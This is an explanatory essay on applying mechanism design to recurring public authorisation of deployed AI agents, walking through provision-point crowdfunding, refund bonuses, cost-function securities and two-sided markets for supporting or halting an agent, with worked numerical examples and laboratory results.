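# Mechanism design for continuing public oversight of deployed AI agents

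## The problem: who decides whether a deployed agent keeps running

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for group decisions so that people pursuing their own interests still reach a sound result. Economists have applied it to auctions, regulation, taxation and voting. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies it to a newer question: whether a deployed AI agent should keep running, and with how much computing power. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out by running code, editing files or operating other systems. The organisation that runs the agent is the deployer.

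Chandra and colleagues separate two questions that discussions of AI safety often mix. The inner loop, as they call it, covers which goals training has instilled in the agent and how well outsiders can check those goals by inspecting or testing the model. The outer loop covers who has permission to operate the agent, for how long, at what scale, with whose money, and answerable to whom. An agent that does exactly what its deployer asked can still harm third parties, and a well-run vote on whether to keep an agent running does not repair bad training.

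Chandra and colleagues' design deals only with the outer loop and depends on competent work by others. Outside evaluators set a safety ceiling, a limit on the agent's compute that public support cannot raise. Chandra and colleagues consider a market in contributions the wrong tool for agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

### A town and its agent

Suppose a town uses an agent to share out its repair crews, its gritting lorries and the spare capacity on its electricity grid. Five residents gain because repairs reach their streets sooner. A sixth owns a cold store, and the agent cuts its power at peak hours. The five each stake 4 units in favour of running the agent for another period, and the cold store's owner stakes 36 against. The numbers come from a worked example by Chandra and colleagues. The example isn't tied to a particular agent, but they rate municipal resource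 allocation a strong fit for their scheme. The units are a governance currency that only verified people hold, separate from the compute the agent runs on.

The agent runs for all six residents or for none, and the objector cannot opt out of its effects, so somebody has to combine six views into one decision. The agent wins a headcount five to one but loses 20 to 36 when the count is by money. A headcount ignores how badly the agent hurts the cold store, while a count of money favours whoever has the most. The 2026 model decides with a rule called the gate, which gives extra weight to the number of contributors on each side and authorises the agent in this case.

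The town doesn't know what residents have at stake, so it has to ask them. A stakeholder's valuation is what one period of running is worth to that person, and it is negative for an objector. A valuation is private when only that person knows it. For example, only the cold-store owner knows what spoiled stock costs her. If no payment depends on the answers, she has an incentive to report 3,600 instead of 36, and supporters can exaggerate too. If the town instead charges people according to the benefit they report, supporters will report too little. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a primer on the field, gives this as a standard reason why worthwhile joint projects fail. Mechanism design usually assumes that valuations are fixed and that the only difficulty is getting people to disclose them. That assumption looks less safe when the agent can influence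 the people who judge it.

In 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible combination of messages. In the town, the messages are the stakes, and the outcome is whether the agent keeps running for the period and who pays what.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth serves each participant's own interest. For example, if a town sets its speed limit at the median of residents' proposals, a resident who wants 30 cannot move the limit closer to 30 by proposing 10. Many familiar procedures lack this property. In the primer's example, Erika might sell Peter a piano at a price halfway between their bids. If the piano is worth 40 to her and he bids 60, a truthful bid gets her a price of 50, while a bid of 50 gets her 55. Peter likewise has a reason to bid less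 than the piano is worth to him, and some sales that would have benefited both of them never happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation captures every worthwhile trade in this setting. Their theorem concerns trade between two people, but it is a good reason to ask what any proposed oversight scheme gives up.

### Consultation, supervision and input into training

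Continuing authorisation means that the people an agent affects decide each period whether that agent may run. Several existing practices resemble it.

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as industry partners. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *People Shaping AI* that participants received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, though less so if the user had to approve an action before it became final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the forum as public consultation that helps companies understand what people expect. The companies kept control of every decision about their own agents. The lab planned another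 forum for 2026, but more forums would not amount to public authorisation without a rule that ties whether an agent runs to the public's answer.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied supervision by a single user in a computational biology laboratory. They found that steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards are each harder than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking how the agents reached the answer would have required reading 90 messages, 7,230 words in all. Users who are formally responsible for an agent but cannot adequately see or control what it does risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

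Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the burden. That would help the user, but supervision would still rest with people who build, run or use the agent, and the cold-store owner does none of these. Handing the decision to an electorate would not remove the difficulty, because residents deciding whether the agent should run for another period need to know what it did in the last one, and they will probably see less of its records than a user does.

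Companies have also asked the public what their models should be like. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about model behaviour. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and adopted changes where the two differed. This is collective input into the inner loop, but a model shaped this way could still be deployed in a town that does not want it.

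*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, to examine each stage of an AI system's development. Groups could have a say over training data, labels, model architecture, training objectives, fine-tuning, the decision to deploy and behaviour at runtime. Before any of these, they could help decide whether to authorise the use case, that is, whether anyone should build an AI system for that purpose at all.

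That decision can be a plain vote, but Bachmann and colleagues focus on a conditional version in which stakeholders agree beforehand on tests and pass marks. For example, people affected by a system that filters job applications might consent only if developers can show that its bias is sufficiently low. The group has to choose which measures count, which is much like electing a committee. It also has to set a threshold for each measure, and using the median of members' answers limits the influence of extreme or strategic ones. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing measures and thresholds together. They also ask for a separate authorisation for each use of a system, since organisations often use one system for several purposes.

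After development, the group may have to decide whether the system met its thresholds, and the authorisation process ends there. Bachmann and colleagues leave monitoring and maintenance after deployment outside their scope because they see these as matters of larger-scale governance, to which their methods are less suited. Yet they note that a model's performance can decay as the data around it shift. Valuations can shift too, since the town's agent may be harmless to the cold store in January but ruinous to it in July. Chandra and colleagues start roughly where this account stops and make the decision a recurring one.

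The two proposals also differ in who takes part. Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone the system affects, often the public at large, represented if necessary by advocacy groups or regulators. Chandra and colleagues' proposal requires a list of verified individuals who can each contribute. A town can draw up such a list, but it is hard to see who could do so for a general-purpose consumer chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues count such chatbots among the poor fits for their proposal.

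Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep up with machines that decide faster than people can oversee them. They call for continuous governance in which humans keep a central role. Recurring authorisation only partly provides this. Residents might vote once a month while the agent acts every second, so the limits they set have to hold between votes.

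### One period from start to finish

Chandra and colleagues call a period a "generation". It runs in this order:

1. Outside evaluators certify the safety ceiling, the scheme's operator publishes it along with the least compute on which the agent can run, and the deployer commits to the approval thresholds and lodges a bond against harm.
2. Stakeholders arrive one after another during a fixed window, see all earlier contributions, and put a stake for or against the agent into escrow.
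3. When the window closes, the operator applies the gate to the two sides' contributions and obtains a yes or no.
4. After a yes, the agent runs under a compute licence, a signed permission that lapses when its budget or its time runs out.
5. Hardware records then establish which model ran and how much compute it used, while an audit or a court-like process settles any claim that it did harm.
6. At settlement the escrowed stakes pay for the agent's compute and its oversight, and if a finding of harm survives challenge, the deployer's bond goes to the objectors whom the agent harmed.
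7. The next period opens, and stakeholders decide again with the record of the last one in front of them.

If the answer at the third step is no, all contributors get their stakes back, with a bonus that rewards those who committed early, and the agent pauses for a review with due process. Chandra and colleagues advise against an instant kill switch, partly because deployers would not accept one and it would invite manipulation.

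### Predicting what contributors will do

None of this shows how people will behave under the rules. A supporter in the town might stake 4, or she might hold back and hope the other four pay. Game theorists predict such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody has a reason to change their own choice.

The basic kind of equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose a stairwell lamp costs 10, two neighbours each value it at 8, and the electrician returns their pledges if the total falls short. If each pledges 5, neither gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both pledging nothing is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither would pay 10 alone for something worth 8. A game can easily have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and a designer would like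 rules under which only the good one is an equilibrium.

When people move in turn, some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats. Suppose the second neighbour threatens never to pay more than 2. Once the first has pledged 5, she gains 3 by paying the missing 5 and nothing by refusing, so she has no reason to carry out her threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each person's strategy to be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

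Private information requires a further refinement, called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each person acts as well as possible given their beliefs about the others, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as they watch the others act. For example, a supporter who arrives late and sees 36 staked against the agent learns something about how much the cold-store owner stands to lose, and chooses her own stake accordingly.

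Chandra and colleagues adopt this last concept because contributions in their model are public, while valuations and beliefs about how the agent will behave are private. They add that it reduces to subgame-perfect equilibrium once those beliefs are common knowledge. That condition seems insufficient, because valuations would still be private and contributors would still draw inferences about them from one another's stakes. The simpler concept is enough only if valuations are common knowledge as well.

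## Contributing towards a threshold, one person after another

The town's agent runs for everyone or for no one, so a supporter who expects her neighbours to stake enough can keep her currency and still have her street gritted. Economists call this free-riding. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system can settle how much of a shared good, such as a flood defence, to supply, because people are tempted to understate what it is worth to them.

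Free-riding harms an oversight scheme in two ways, because stakes fund the agent's compute and oversight and are also the main evidence of how much residents care. A supporter who stakes nothing because she hopes others will stake enough to pass the decision looks the same as a resident who is indifferent.

### Thresholds and refunds

The neighbours' collection for a stairwell lamp was a small provision-point mechanism, a type of scheme that makes free-riding risky. The organiser announces a deadline and a total, called the provision point, and refunds everybody if contributions haven't reached it by then. Someone who values the project at θ and contributes x therefore gains θ − x if it goes ahead, and neither gains nor loses if it doesn't.

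Suppose three residents want the agent to run for another period, nobody objects, and the provision point is 15. The period is worth 10 to Asha, 8 to Bram and 6 to Cleo, or 24 in all. If each contributes 5, the agent runs, and they gain 5, 3 and 1. As with the lamp, this is a Nash equilibrium, and so is nobody contributing.

If all three people pledge 1, none of them gains by covering the shortfall alone, just as when nobody pledges. Asha, for example, would have to add 12 for something worth 10 to her. Free-riding can persist even when the agent runs. If Asha gives 9 and Bram gives 6, Cleo pays nothing and gains 6, and none of them can do better by changing only their own contribution.

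Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, nevertheless reached an optimistic conclusion about this mechanism. They assumed that everyone knows everyone's valuation. They then discarded equilibria in which someone uses a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, and equilibria that would no longer hold if people occasionally made small mistakes. The remaining outcomes are those in the core, meaning that no group of residents could do better by making its own arrangement. In the example, the agent therefore runs.

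Real contributors may not fully follow this reasoning, and the argument is also limited in theory. Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, point out that it rules out the low-contribution equilibria only when people face a single project. It would not rule them out for a town that had to authorise several agents in the same month.

### Paying contributors when the project fails

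Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, added a payment for people who contribute to a project that misses its target. Tabarrok had proposed a similar scheme in 1998 for cases where people can only say yes or no. In Zubrickas's version a sponsor sets aside a pot B. Write X for the total contributed and h for the provision point. A person who contributed x then gains:

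- θ − x if X reaches h
- (x / X) × B if X falls short of h, on top of the refund

Suppose the pot is 3. If nobody has contributed, Cleo can pledge 1 and expect to collect the whole pot. If all three have pledged 1, each stands to receive a bonus of 1, and Cleo can increase her bonus to 1.5 by raising her pledge to 2, half the new total. At any total below 15, somebody gains by pledging more, so the total cannot settle there.

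The competition stops at 15. If each person contributes 5, Cleo gains 1 when the agent runs. If she contributes slightly less, the project fails and she collects just under a third of the pot, which is just under 1. She therefore has no reason to give less, and Asha and Bram have even less reason to do so.

The pot must not be too large. When the agent runs, the three residents together gain 24 − 15 = 9. If the pot were bigger than 9, at least one of them would do better by letting the project fail, and no equilibrium would exist. Below that limit, in equilibrium nobody contributes more than the fraction h / (h + B) of her valuation. With a pot of 3, the fraction is five-sixths, which rules out the outcome where Asha pays 9.

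With a pot of exactly 9, only one equilibrium remains, in which Asha gives 6.25, Bram 5 and Cleo 3.75. Each gives 62.5% of what the period is worth to them. Economists call such charges Lindahl prices, and Zubrickas showed that his mechanism can make them the only equilibrium. But to choose 9, the sponsor would have to know the sum of the residents' valuations, which is private information.

In the crowdfunding theory, a sponsor never pays the bonus on a worthwhile project, because such a project always reaches its target in equilibrium. In oversight, however, refusing to authorise an agent is a legitimate answer and sometimes the right one, and somebody has to pay the bonus each time that happens. Chandra and colleagues specify how the bonus depends on what a contributor did, but not who would fund it.

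### The race to the deadline

So far the three residents have chosen their contributions without seeing one another's. On a crowdfunding site, and in the 2026 scheme, people arrive over days and can see what others have already contributed. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari showed in *Crowdfunding Public Projects with Provision Point* (2016) why this undermines Zubrickas's bonus. They were concerned that civic crowdfunding often fails. On Spacehive, a British platform, 44% of posted projects had reached their targets. Two of the three later worked on the 2026 model.

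Asha's bonus in Zubrickas's scheme is the same whether she contributes on the first morning or in the last minute. She therefore loses nothing by waiting, and she may find that the others have covered the cost. If everybody reasons this way, all the contributions arrive at the deadline, and the residents again choose at the same time without seeing one another's choices.

The equilibrium in which the project is funded still exists in theory, but people can easily fail to reach it. Suppose 10 of the required 15 has come in seconds before the deadline. Asha and Bram might each expect the other to pay the last 5, so neither pays and the project fails. Or both might pay, and 5 is wasted. Later papers call this the race condition.

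### Securities that get dearer as the total grows

The 2016 answer is based on prediction markets, where people buy securities that pay 1 unit if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An automated market maker, a program that sells to anyone at a price set by a formula, often runs such a market. The formula is a cost function C(q), which gives the total money people have paid once they hold q securities. Someone who buys r more pays C(q + r) − C(q).

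Chandra, Gujar and Narahari treat every contribution as a purchase of securities that pay out if the project fails. A person who contributes x when q securities are outstanding receives

r = C⁻¹(x + C(q)) − q

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of the cost function. She gains θ − x if the project goes ahead and r − x if it doesn't. The payout replaces the ordinary refund, so her profit from failure is r − x and not r.

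Under the cost function, splitting a purchase into smaller ones must not change its total cost, and the price must be defined and vary smoothly at every point. Buying must never lower the price, which makes the function convex and is why later contributors get fewer securities for the same money. No purchase may guarantee a profit, and the sponsor's possible loss must have a limit.

A further condition, sufficient liquidity, applies only to crowdfunding. It requires each extra unit contributed to buy more than one security. Otherwise people would have no reason to contribute more when a project is about to fail, and failure would again be an equilibrium.

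Prediction markets usually also let any trader move the price to match her own beliefs. The 2016 design deliberately prevents this, since contributors can buy only securities on failure and cannot sell them. Chandra and colleagues nonetheless list all seven conditions as requirements in the 2026 model, including this one.

The logarithmic cost function is the easiest to work through:

C(q) = b ln(1 + e^(q/b))

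The sponsor chooses b, which sets how slowly the price rises. With b = 10, C(0) = 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. Asha contributes 5 first, which raises C to 11.93. Solving 10 ln(1 + e^(q/10)) = 11.93 gives q ≈ 8.3, the number of securities she receives. Bram then contributes 5, which raises C to 16.93. This corresponds to about 14.9 securities outstanding, so he receives the additional 6.6.

| Contributor, in order of arrival | Contribution | Securities received | Profit if the project fails |
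|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Bram | 5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Cleo's contribution of 5 would complete the total, so her last figure is roughly what she would collect by stopping just short. Completing the total brings her slightly more, 6 − 5 = 1, so she does.

The price of a security starts at 0.50, rises to 0.70 after Asha's contribution and 0.82 after Bram's, and never reaches 1. A unit of currency therefore buys more than one security, and the liquidity condition holds for any positive b. A quadratic cost function satisfies the condition only if b exceeds two-thirds of the provision point. With a smaller b, people who arrive after much of the total has been raised gain nothing by contributing.

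The sponsor never pays more than b ln 2, which is 6.9 here. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari require b to be less than the residents' joint gain divided by ln 2, which is 9 / 0.693, or about 13. Zubrickas's limit on the pot imposes the same restriction, that failure must not be worth more to the contributors than success.

Under these conditions they prove that the game has subgame-perfect equilibria in which everybody contributes on arrival and the total exactly equals the provision point. Nobody gives so much that her securities would pay more than the project is worth to her. They describe the resulting cap on contributions as falling when more securities are outstanding, but for a convex cost function it rises. Cleo would give at most 3.4 if she came first and up to 5.1 if she came third. The equilibrium still holds despite this error, but the rising cap means that a person who arrives early,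 and has the better bonus to fall back on, will accept a smaller share of the cost.

The price in this market is also a poor forecast of failure, because it rises towards 1 as the total nears the target, when failure is becoming less likely.

### Early commitment in the 2026 model

Chandra and colleagues keep the securities and run a separate market for contributions against the agent, with slightly different accounting. When a side's stakes come back after a refusal, each contributor on that side receives her whole stake plus a bonus that grows with the number of securities she holds. They leave the exact bonus schedule open.

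By their early-commitment result, Proposition 5.4, a stakeholder never does better by delaying, and does strictly worse if the answer turns out to be no and the bonus actually shrinks with time. The proof holds fixed the side Asha supports, the amount she stakes and what everybody else will have staked by the deadline. The operator applies the gate only to the final contributions, so her 5 counts equally whenever she puts it in. Her gain if the agent runs doesn't depend on timing either. Only the bonus does, and it never grows as she waits.

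The result holds only if the timing of one person's contribution does not affect what others contribute. In the three-person example, if Asha stakes 5 on the first day, Bram and Cleo need to find only 10. If she waits, Bram might put in 7 and Cleo 5 to keep the agent running, and Asha can then reach the threshold with 3, which saves her 2.

The early bonus cannot offset this saving, because she would collect it only if the agent were refused. The more confident a supporter is that the agent will pass, the less the bonus encourages her to contribute early. Contributing on arrival is the best response to people who ignore timing, but not to everyone in a scheme where contributions are public, a restriction that Chandra and colleagues acknowledge.

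### Waiting to see how the agent behaves

The proof also treats each person's side and amount as fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who wants to wait because she hasn't made up her mind.

Dana runs a delivery firm in the town. Running the agent for another period will be worth either 10 or −10 to her, depending on how it handles a spell of frost. She leans towards the agent and could stake 5 in its favour on the first day, or she could wait and watch. Suppose the bonus is sized as in the logarithmic example, and waiting cuts hers from 3.3 to 1.6. She loses that 1.7 only if the answer is no, so if she thinks the probability of a no is one half, waiting lowers her expected bonus by about 0.9.

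Suppose the agent handles the frost badly after her early stake tipped the decision in its favor. She loses 10, and her stake of 5 is also spent. Had she waited and staked against the agent, it would have stopped, and she would have got her 5 back with a bonus of 1.6, leaving her 16.6 better off. Waiting is therefore better if the chance is more than about one in twenty that what she learns makes her switch sides and that her stake then decides the result.

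In a town of thousands, one person's stake would almost never be decisive, so the bonus might be enough to bring Dana in early. In a consortium of a dozen laboratories sharing an agent, the bonus probably wouldn't be enough. Shared scientific computing is one of the uses that Chandra and colleagues rate a strong fit.

It isn't clear from the 2026 model whether Dana could watch the agent during the window. In the sequence of steps, the run, the audit and the settlement all come before the next window opens. On that reading, she has last period's record from the start and can learn during the window only from other people's stakes. But the compute licence lasts until the deadline of the next window, which suggests that the agent keeps running while people contribute. If so, stakeholders could gather new evidence until the last day, and the bonus would reward them for committing before they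 had it.

For a park or a library, early money only helps, since it encourages others to give and nobody expects to learn much about the project in the meantime. Overseers of an agent have more reason to want late, informed judgements. The recurring design makes judging too early less harmful, because a mistaken yes lasts only one period and Dana can change sides in the next.

### Confidence that changes during the window

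In the 2016 model, the running total is all that contributors know about whether a project will reach its target. Damle and Gujar (2024), in *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs*, represent each contributor's belief that it will as a probability that can rise or fall at every step, and the changes can depend on the total so far and the time left. They return to a bonus like Zubrickas's, which does not depend on when people contribute, and add an earlier round that rewards people for reporting their beliefs.

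If a contributor's confidence has no tendency to rise or fall, she waits for the deadline and the race returns. If it does have a tendency, she contributes when her expected bonus is at its highest. That bonus is small when she is almost sure the project will succeed, because she probably won't receive it. It is also small when she is almost sure of failure, because she would then commit very little. For people who start out at least 50% confident, the peak comes at a confidence of

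√(B/h) / (1 + √(B/h))

With a pot of 3 and a target of 15, this is 31%. A confident contributor whose confidence is rising should therefore contribute on arrival, while one whose confidence is falling should wait until it has dropped to 31%. Among people who start below 50%, and under some limits on their valuations and rewards, those losing confidence contribute at once and those gaining it wait for the deadline.

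Damle and Gujar conclude that organisers may sometimes not need securities. That seems optimistic as a design principle, since organisers don't control whether people's confidence rises or falls. The evidence that beliefs change in this way is also weak. They plot the contributions of two randomly chosen participants in a laboratory experiment who kept giving after the bonus period had ended. But anyone who values a project has a reason to keep giving then, whether or not her beliefs have changed.

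Their model doesn't help much with Dana either. In it, people can change their minds about whether a project will reach its target, but Dana is unsure whether she wants the project to reach it.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Economists at Purdue University and their co-authors have tested refund bonuses in a series of experiments. In the first, Cason and Zubrickas's *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), participants chose their contributions simultaneously and were offered large bonuses of 25, 50 or 75% of their contribution. Participants broadly followed the incentives. Funding rates even fell when the bonus was very high, as expected if failure becomes too attractive.

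Cason and Zubrickas's 2019 experiment was closer to a crowdfunding site. They put 120 undergraduates into groups of ten. In each round, the computer gave each participant a randomly drawn private value for a project, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and the group had two minutes to raise 300. Participants saw each contribution as it came in and could contribute as often as they liked, but could not take anything back. If the project failed, contributors got a refund plus a bonus of 0, 10 or 20% of what they had put in.

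When two projects competed for the group's money, a 20% bonus raised the share that reached the target from about 30% to about 60%. When there was only one project, 58% succeeded without the bonus, and adding it made no significant difference. This fits the limit on Bagnoli and Lipman's argument. With a single project, people mostly reached a good equilibrium without a bonus, so a bonus that removes the bad equilibria had little effect.

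Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, used the same set-up to study timing. The data came from 280 undergraduates, 80 of them from the earlier experiment. Two projects were always on offer. They compared no bonus, a 20% bonus on contributions at any time, and a 20% bonus on contributions in the first minute only.

| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
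|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that reached 300 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of those that didn't | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average total after one minute | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Median second at which one person could profitably complete the total | 88 | 110 | 58 |
| Average bonus paid per project | none | 21.4 | 12.8 |

Both bonuses worked better than no bonus. The difference between 60.5% and 67.0% was not statistically significant, so the case for restricting the bonus to the first minute rests mainly on its lower cost and its effect on when people contributed. When the bonus was available throughout, contributions built up slowly and participants rushed to finish in the last seconds, much as in the theory of the race to the deadline. Success rates fell over successive rounds in all three conditions, as participants left more and more to the end. The same drift might occur in a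 scheme that asks the same residents to contribute every month.

Participants in the experiment also reacted to when others contributed, which the restriction in Proposition 5.4 rules out. Without a bonus, those who saw little early cooperation were significantly less likely to contribute in the second minute, a reaction that favoured early giving. The reaction in the three-person example also violates the restriction, but it made silence profitable for Asha, because Bram and Cleo responded by giving more.

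The experiment did not test securities. Its bonus stopped after one minute, whereas the value of securities declines continuously as money comes in. The bonus was also a flat 20%, whereas in the worked example Asha's potential profit is 66% of her contribution and Cleo's is 17%.

A more serious limit for applying the results to oversight is that every project was worth funding. The lowest total value in any round was 469, against a cost of 300. More approvals were therefore always better, so the experiment could not show whether a bonus helps a group reject a project it should reject. Cason and colleagues suggest that question for future work.

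*Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), published in *Management Science* in 2025, does include bad projects. In its experiment, 168 students, nearly all undergraduates, took turns as entrepreneurs and investors. Each project needed $1 from each of two investors. A good project returned $3 to each investor, and a bad one lost their money. An investor could instead take a safe $1.50. Entrepreneurs knew whether their project was good, while investors each had only a one-in-four chance of being warned about a bad one.

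In one version, entrepreneurs chose whether to promise a $1 bonus to an investor who turned out to be the only backer. In the other, the computer assigned the bonus at random. When entrepreneurs chose, they offered it on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, since the owner of a bad project was more likely to have to pay it. Investors correctly took the offer as a sign of a good project, and funded 45.9% of good projects when entrepreneurs chose, compared with 17.5% when the bonus was random. For bad projects the figures were nearly the same, at 12.7% and 13.5%.

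A deployer that volunteered to pay the bonus could similarly signal that it expected stakeholders to say yes. That expectation is evidence of a good agent only to the extent that stakeholders judge the agent accurately. If the rules require every deployer to pay the bonus, as in the 2026 scheme, paying it sends no such signal. That bonus has more in common with the random version, which made people more willing to back bad projects as well as good ones. Investors funded 21.1% of bad projects with a random bonus and 6.1% of those without one.

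The same three economists have since extended the idea to owners who hold out against a joint sale, such as neighbours whose plots are worth more together. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that refund bonuses reduced such holdouts too.

Experiments with students are a reasonable test of whether people respond to a bonus and whether they wait until the last second, and the results on both points are fairly consistent. In other respects, the experiments differ greatly from overseeing an agent. In the two crowdfunding experiments, each participant knew before contributing exactly what a project was worth to them, which was between 40 cents and $2 in real money. Dana would have far more at stake and would be much less sure how much. The experiments also included no one like the cold-store owner, because every participant stood to gain if a project reached its target.

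## Letting opponents contribute: one market to authorise, one to halt

In an ordinary crowdfunding campaign, contributions cannot be negative, so the most the cold-store owner can do to oppose a project is give nothing. A neighbour who has never heard of the agent also gives nothing, and the organiser cannot tell the two apart. If supporters raise 15, the agent runs, whether she loses 1 or 1,000 as a result.

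A refund bonus can make the record of support less accurate. An opponent who is confident that the campaign will fall short can pledge money to the agent and collect the bonus, and the organiser will count her as a supporter.

When several projects compete for money, an opponent of one could fund the others. The forum post *Negative votes in quadratic funding* compares this with voting against the project under quadratic voting, where n votes for or against an option cost n² tokens. With five options, one vote against option A costs 1 token, while setting A back just as far by casting one vote for each of the other four costs 4. In a town with a single agent, an opponent has no others to fund, so she needs a way to oppose it directly.

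### Two targets, and the first one reached decides

*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2019) gives opponents a market of their own. Its example is a rubbish dump that some residents welcome and others want built elsewhere. Supporters contribute towards a provision point h₁ and objectors towards a rejection point h₂. Whichever side reaches its target first decides whether the project goes ahead.

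Damle and colleagues suggest basing the rejection point on the cost of the alternative. For the dump, that is the cost of building it elsewhere. For a dam, it is what the government would have to spend to supply the area with water and electricity by other means. The town might use the cost of scheduling its repair crews by hand. But that cost has little to do with how badly the agent harms the cold store, so objectors could face a high target when the harm is severe and a low one when it is trivial.

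The scheme has two versions. PPRN extends Zubrickas's bonus, which uses a pot B, and PPSN extends the 2016 design, which uses securities. In the table, θ is again a person's valuation and x her contribution, and R is the number of securities she holds. X₁ and X₂ are the total contributions for and against.

| Version and side chosen | Payoff if the agent runs | Payoff if it is halted |
|---|---|---|
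| PPRN, for | θ − x | xB / (X₁ + X₂) |
| PPRN, against | θ + xB / (X₁ + X₂) | −x |
| PPSN, for | θ − x | R − x |
| PPSN, against | θ + R − x | −x |

In both versions the winning side pays and the losing side gets its money back with a bonus. The cold-store owner would therefore have to pay to stop the agent from spoiling her stock. Damle and colleagues let the government decide what happens to that money.

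The formulas leave open what happens if neither side reaches its target by the deadline. Supporters' payoffs are calculated as if the project does not go ahead, while objectors' payoffs are calculated as if it does. Damle and colleagues argue that at least one side always reaches its target in equilibrium, but in practice both could easily miss, so an oversight scheme needs a default. In the 2026 model, the agent stops unless the conditions for running are met.

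### The same refund on either side

With two markets, people might choose a side for its refund. In the logarithmic example with b = 10, Asha and Bram have each contributed 5 in favour and nobody has contributed against. Cleo, who values the period at 6, has 5 to contribute. Her 5 would buy 5.8 securities in the market for the agent, but 8.3 in the market against it, where she would be the first contributor. She might therefore back a halt to get the better refund.

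Damle and colleagues remove this temptation with a common refund scheme. The operator takes Q, the smaller of the two markets' totals of issued securities, and gives a contributor

R = C⁻¹(x + C(Q)) − Q

securities, whichever side she chooses. Here Q is zero, so Cleo receives 8.3 on either side. Her contribution still moves the price in her chosen market by the ordinary amount.

The scheme weakens two properties of the 2016 design. One is the reward for contributing early, which disappears when opposition is slow to appear. As long as one market is empty, Q stays at zero, and a supporter gets the same terms on the last day as on the first.

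It also makes refunds more expensive. If Asha, Bram and Cleo each put 5 into the market for the agent and then lost, they would each make a profit of 3.3, costing the sponsor 10 in all. With the original securities, the sponsor could never lose more than 6.9. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari also ensured that nobody gained by splitting a contribution. Under the common refund, Asha could raise her profit from 3.3 to almost 5 by splitting her 5 into fifty contributions of 0.1.

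### Honesty as a tie-break

Equal refunds are not enough to show that people will choose their true side. Damle and colleagues add the assumption that everyone considers the two outcomes equally likely. The expected payoffs in PPSN are then:

- for: ½(θ − x) + ½(R − x) = ½(θ + R) − x
- against: ½(−x) + ½(θ + R − x) = ½(θ + R) − x

Cleo's expected payoff is about 2.2 whichever side she contributes to. Damle and colleagues correctly conclude that nobody has a reason to depart from her true preference, but she has no reason to follow it either. People reveal their preferences in this equilibrium only because the proof assumes that anyone who is indifferent between the two sides chooses honestly.

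The tie disappears as soon as beliefs move away from one half. Suppose Cleo sees 10 of the required 15 in the market for the agent and puts its chance of running at 60%. Contributing in favour is now worth 1.9 to her and contributing against is worth 3.6. In general, contributing for the agent beats contributing against it by

R × (probability of a halt − probability of running)

The valuation θ has dropped out, so each person does best to back the side she expects to lose, whether or not she wants it to win. From the contributions, the town would learn which side people expect to lose, but nothing about what they want.

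Damle and colleagues themselves showed that a supporter who expects the project to go ahead will contribute against it, and that an objector who expects it to fail will contribute in favour. They present this as an obstacle to combining PPSN with extra rewards for reporting beliefs, but the problem lies in PPSN itself, because those rewards cancel out of the comparison. The conference version of their *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) concedes that PPSN is not incentive compatible, but still describes it as aggregating preferences truthfully.

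The calculation also leaves out the chance that a contribution changes the outcome, which is a reason to be honest. If Cleo's 5 would decide the outcome, she gains 1 by backing the agent and loses 5 by backing a halt.

### Whether the larger side wins

Damle and colleagues conclude that the project goes ahead if the majority prefers it, meaning that supporters' valuations add up to at least as much as objectors' losses. In the town's original dispute, five residents have 4 each at stake and one has 36, so that one resident counts as the majority.

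Damle and colleagues state, without deriving it, that when both sides value the outcome enough to reach their targets, the side with the larger total gets there faster. *Aggregating Citizen Preferences for Public Projects Through Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same work, repeats the conclusion, also without a derivation.

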